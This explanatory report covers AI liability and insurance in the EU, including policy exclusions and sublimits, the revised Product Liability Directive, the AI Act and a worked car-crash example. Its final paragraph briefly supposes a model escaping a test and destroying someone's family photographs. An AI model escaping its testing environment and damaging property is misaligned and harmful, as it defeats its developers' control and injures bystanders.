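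A 2026 study coded 55 classes of AI threat against 26 insurance products and exclusions. That makes 1,430 possible pairings, far more than a company could review with its broker at each renewal. Such coding can identify apparent gaps and overlaps, but it can't determine how a court would interpret a disputed clause.

### Whether to exclude AI

With an exclusion, an insurer knows what it has promised to cover. When a policy is silent on AI, the insurer charges nothing specific for the risk, and the insurer and the policyholder may discover only after a loss that they understood the policy differently. Such disagreements can take years to resolve, and the Merck dispute took more than six. An exclusion also limits accumulation risk, which is the risk that one event leads to claims on many policies at once.

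But this protection harms customers who use AI as one tool among many. Professional indemnity insurers already charge for the risk that a consultant will give a client a wrong number. If an exclusion removes that cover whenever AI helped to produce the number, a firm that uses AI for most of its work could pay for a policy that rarely pays out. Courts generally read unclear exclusions in the policyholder's favour, so a badly drafted one might not even settle what is covered.

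An insurer has little reason to exclude a single professional error, because it has long experience of such errors and can limit what it pays for each. It has more reason to exclude a fault that affects many policyholders at once, but it could limit that loss without excluding AI altogether. One way is to set a sublimit, which is a lower cap for one type of loss. If each of the 1,000 companies in the earlier example had a €250,000 sublimit for faults in a shared model, the worst year would cost €250 million instead of €1 billion.

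A shared fault is hard to define. Applying the sublimit to every AI error would cut the consultancy's payout from €1.9 million to €250,000. If the sublimit applied only when the same fault harmed many companies, the insurer would have to find out whether the chatbot had given other firms the same false figure, and most of them might never notice the error.

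## Who is liable under EU law when AI causes harm

In December 2026, the European Union's rules on defective products will extend to software, including AI. A change in liability law like this can raise an insurer's costs even when its policies stay the same.

### The liability gap AGCS saw in 2018

Allianz explained in 2018 that the law could not hold an AI system responsible for its decisions, and that a manufacturer or programmer was generally liable only for defects. But an AI system might cause harm because of how it interpreted a situation. If nobody could trace the resulting decision to the system's design or manufacture, existing law did not establish who was liable.

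Michael Bruch, then head of emerging trends at AGCS, warned that leaving such cases to the courts could become expensive and inefficient. He proposed that expert agencies develop a framework of "limited tort liability" for designers, manufacturers and sellers of AI products. (Tort law governs compensation for harm outside a contract.) The American lawyer Matthew Scherer had made a similar proposal in 2016, in which an agency would certify AI systems as safe. Makers of certified systems would have limited liability, while makers of uncertified ones would face strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault.

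The gap was probably narrower than AGCS suggested. How an AI system interprets the world depends largely on its training, which a court could treat as part of its design. A company that used the system carelessly could also be liable. Proof was the greater obstacle, because an injured person might have to explain what was wrong with a model that even its developer didn't fully understand. Limits on manufacturers' liability would also have suited AGCS, which insured many of them.

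### Allianz's comments on the EU reforms

Allianz Commercial's 2024 report on liability trends covers the revised Product Liability Directive in its part on collective actions, in which many claimants sue together. The "robo law" part does not discuss EU reform. Allianz Commercial wrote that the directive significantly extends the scope of liability and makes it easier for consumers to sue. It also pointed to the EU's Representative Actions Directive, which lets consumer organisations bring collective claims. Together, the two directives could lead to a very large lawsuit over one defect in a popular product.

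In its January 2026 Risk Barometer, Allianz Commercial noted that the revised directive covers AI, software and digital systems across the supply chain. It listed several new liability exposures, including uncertainty over who is responsible for harmful AI output. It also expected guidelines and further rules to keep changing key liability concepts under the AI Act. The November 2026 press release in LiveNews.co.nz mentions neither law.

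These brief remarks don't work through who would pay for a particular accident. A company has to consult the legal text and lawyers' commentary for that.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and expressly treats software as a product. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) is the text of the same law shortly before its official publication. Its recitals, introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the rules, treat AI developers as manufacturers and software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud.

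Liability under the directive is strict. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

The claimant can sue the manufacturer, a company that sells the product under its own brand, or the maker of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are also liable. A company that substantially modifies a product and then sells it counts as a manufacturer too. A firm that retrains a general chatbot to recommend medicine doses and sells the result could therefore be liable as its manufacturer.

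The directive exempts free and open-source software that developers supply non-commercially. A manufacturer that builds such software into a product is still liable for its defects, but has no claim against the developers under the directive. The manufacturer's insurer may then have nobody to recover its payout from.

Only individuals are entitled to compensation, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use for work. Compensation also covers financial losses that follow from the damage, such as lost wages. It does not cover damage to the defective product itself or to property that the owner uses only for work. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that the old €500 deductible for property damage disappears.

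Insurers have more reason to worry about the end of liability caps. The 1985 directive let countries limit a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, and Germany set its limit at €85 million. The new directive forbids such limits, so one faulty AI model used in thousands of products could cost a manufacturer and its insurers far more.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after sale. Under the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. This comes close to directly answering AGCS's 2018 argument, because it makes the manufacturer responsible for how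 a system interprets a situation.

The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new period, and under the recitals an AI system's continuous learning can count as one. The ten years could restart several times for a system that keeps learning, which makes it hard for an insurer to know when its exposure ends.

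### Proof and defences

Once a claimant shows that their claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an alert from an international law firm, warns that disclosure may extend to advice from a company's in-house lawyers, because many EU countries do not treat it as privileged.

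A court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant withholds evidence it has to disclose, if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.

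Another presumption may matter more for AI. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, the claimant only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity and don't require the claimant to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions with evidence.

A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It cannot use that defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates.

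It can also avoid liability by proving that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. It is uncertain how this "development risk" defence applies to AI. A developer might argue that nobody could have predicted a particular error, while the claimant replies that errors of that general kind were well known. The directive does not specify whether the defence depends on the particular error or the general kind. It lets countries exclude the defence, as Finland will continue to do, according to Reed Smith.

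### Late and uneven national laws

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps and five had made no visible progress. On 4 December, Januschewsky reported that the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament.

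If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but this may not produce the same result. An insurer could therefore face different outcomes for the same AI defect in two countries.

The new directive originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old directive covered those placed on the market before that date, so neither covered products placed on the market on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed this gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December". Because older products generally stay under the old rules, claims under the new ones will build up gradually.

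The national laws will also differ in substance. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier to use the presumption for complex cases, although the directive generally forbids countries from setting stricter or looser rules than its own. Reed Smith expects courts may have to decide whether such differences are lawful.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets duties according to risk and lets authorities fine companies that breach them, but it gives injured people no right to compensation. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, including some that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or serve as safety components in regulated products.

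The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must manage its risks, test its accuracy, document how it works and build in logging and human oversight. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and retain the logs it controls.

For most large companies, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for breaching a duty for high-risk AI systems. National law determines whether insurance can pay these fines. Many legal systems restrict insurance against penalties for a company's own wrongdoing, and policies often cover fines only where the law allows it. The cost of responding to an investigation is easier to insure.

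The bans have applied since February 2025 and the first duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the original text, most high-risk duties would apply from August 2026, and those for AI in certain regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Companies should therefore check for amendments before relying on the original timetable.

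A breach of the AI Act can also help a claimant under the Product Liability Directive. Suppose a medical device uses high-risk AI but lacks the logging the Act requires, and a patient is hurt. The recitals say that a court should presume a defect if mandatory logging is missing. A purely administrative breach, such as a missing entry in a public register, would probably not have this effect because the rule doesn't protect patients from injury. A requirement that does not yet apply can't trigger the presumption either, so postponing the high-risk duties would delay this help for claimants.

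### A car crash in 2029

Suppose a German carmaker sells a car in 2027 with an emergency-braking system that relies on AI from a French supplier. In 2029 the carmaker updates the system, which then fails to brake for a cyclist at dusk while the driver is looking at a phone. The cyclist breaks a leg, loses €20,000 in wages and needs a new bicycle for €1,500. Germany has by then written the directive into its law.

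The revised directive applies because the carmaker placed the car on the market after 8 December 2026. The cyclist can sue the carmaker and, if the AI component was defective, its supplier. Each can be liable for the full amount. The cyclist can claim for the broken leg, the lost wages and the bicycle, but could not claim for the bicycle if they used it only for work.

The cyclist then has to prove a defect. Nobody can expect a braking system to prevent every collision, so one failure isn't conclusive, but the court must consider that the system exists to prevent harm and didn't do so. The carmaker's test results might show that the update made the system worse at detecting cyclists in poor light. If the carmaker disobeyed a court order to disclose those results, the court would presume a defect.

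The court would also presume a defect if the system breached mandatory vehicle safety rules designed to prevent such crashes. For cars, these rules come mainly from EU type-approval law, so the cyclist would not normally rely on the AI Act. If the technical evidence was still too complex for the cyclist to prove a defect, they could succeed by showing that one was likely.

Collisions are a typical result of a braking system that doesn't detect cyclists, so the court would presume that the defect caused the injury. The carmaker could rebut that presumption by showing that even a perfect system would have had too little distance to stop the car.

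The carmaker can't argue that the defect arose after the sale, because its own update introduced it. The driver also failed to prevent the collision, as in the truck crash that Hinton described, but this does not reduce what the carmaker owes the victim. National law may let the carmaker recover a share from the driver. If the cyclist had been riding without lights, the court could reduce the compensation.

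The driver's motor insurer would probably pay the cyclist first, since motor liability insurance is compulsory in the EU. The directive lets anyone who takes over an injured person's legal rights bring the claim, so the motor insurer could then try to recover its money from the carmaker. If it succeeded, the carmaker's product liability insurer would pay for a crash that motor insurance might otherwise have covered. Allianz sells both kinds of insurance, so it could be on either side of the dispute.

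### Losses of money alone

The directive would not help the retailer that lost €2 million after its consultancy passed on a hallucinated market figure. The retailer is a company, and under the recitals, purely financial loss should not by itself lead to liability. An individual who lost savings by following an AI system's investment advice could not claim either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise states that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is strictly liable for harm to people, but not for lost money.

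Claims for such losses depend mainly on contracts and national negligence law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made some fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. National law would still have determined which losses could be compensated. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

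By October 2026 some European lawmakers wanted new rules. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps that the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies behind an AI system. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers are split. A Green member remarked that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes in their house. The revised directive already treats AI that injures someone in much the same way as an exploding charger, which is an ordinary product liability case. The case for new rules is stronger for financial losses, which the directive leaves out.

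### Higher costs or easier pricing

Product liability insurers will probably pay out more under the new rules. More companies will be liable, for more kinds of product and damage, and claimants will find it easier to prove their cases. Existing policies will often cover the extra cost of injury claims but may not cover other parts of the new liability. Reed Smith advises companies to check how their product liability, cyber and technology errors and omissions policies treat software, lost data and psychological injury.

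According to the recitals, the reform gives businesses more legal certainty. That can lower premiums even if claims rise, because insurers charge for uncertainty as well as for expected claims. Suppose an insurer expects claims of €10 million from a group of manufacturers and adds €5 million because it can't predict how courts will treat AI. If clearer rules raised expected claims to €12 million but let the insurer cut the added amount to €2 million, the premium would fall from €15 million to €14 million.

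In the first few years, however, expected claims and uncertainty are likely to increase. Courts have yet to decide when an AI case is excessively difficult to prove, and several countries will be late with their laws. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions. At a roundtable in March 2026, business leaders and lawyers warned that inconsistent national laws could increase litigation risk. The laws are inconsistent, though businesses have an interest in narrow rules because they are the likely defendants.

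Pricing should become easier as judgments accumulate, because the directive requires countries to publish final judgments from their appeal and highest courts and the Commission to collect them in a public database. By December 2030 the Commission must also report on how the directive is working, including whether companies can still get product liability insurance.

### What remains of the 2018 gap

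For people injured by a commercial AI product, the directive closes most of the gap that AGCS described. A manufacturer can be liable even if the harmful behaviour emerged after sale and nobody can fully explain it. The EU did not adopt the limited liability that AGCS wanted. Under the AI Act, some high-risk products need an independent check before sale, but passing it does not cap the manufacturer's liability. The development risk defence could still leave some injured people without compensation.

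Liability is less clear when AI causes harm before it reaches the market. Jahangir notes that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible during testing. If a model escaped a test and destroyed someone's family photographs, the developer could argue that it had neither placed the model on the market nor put it into service. The owner of the photographs might then have to prove negligence under national law. A company whose systems the model damaged would have to rely on national law in any case, because the directive compensates only individuals.
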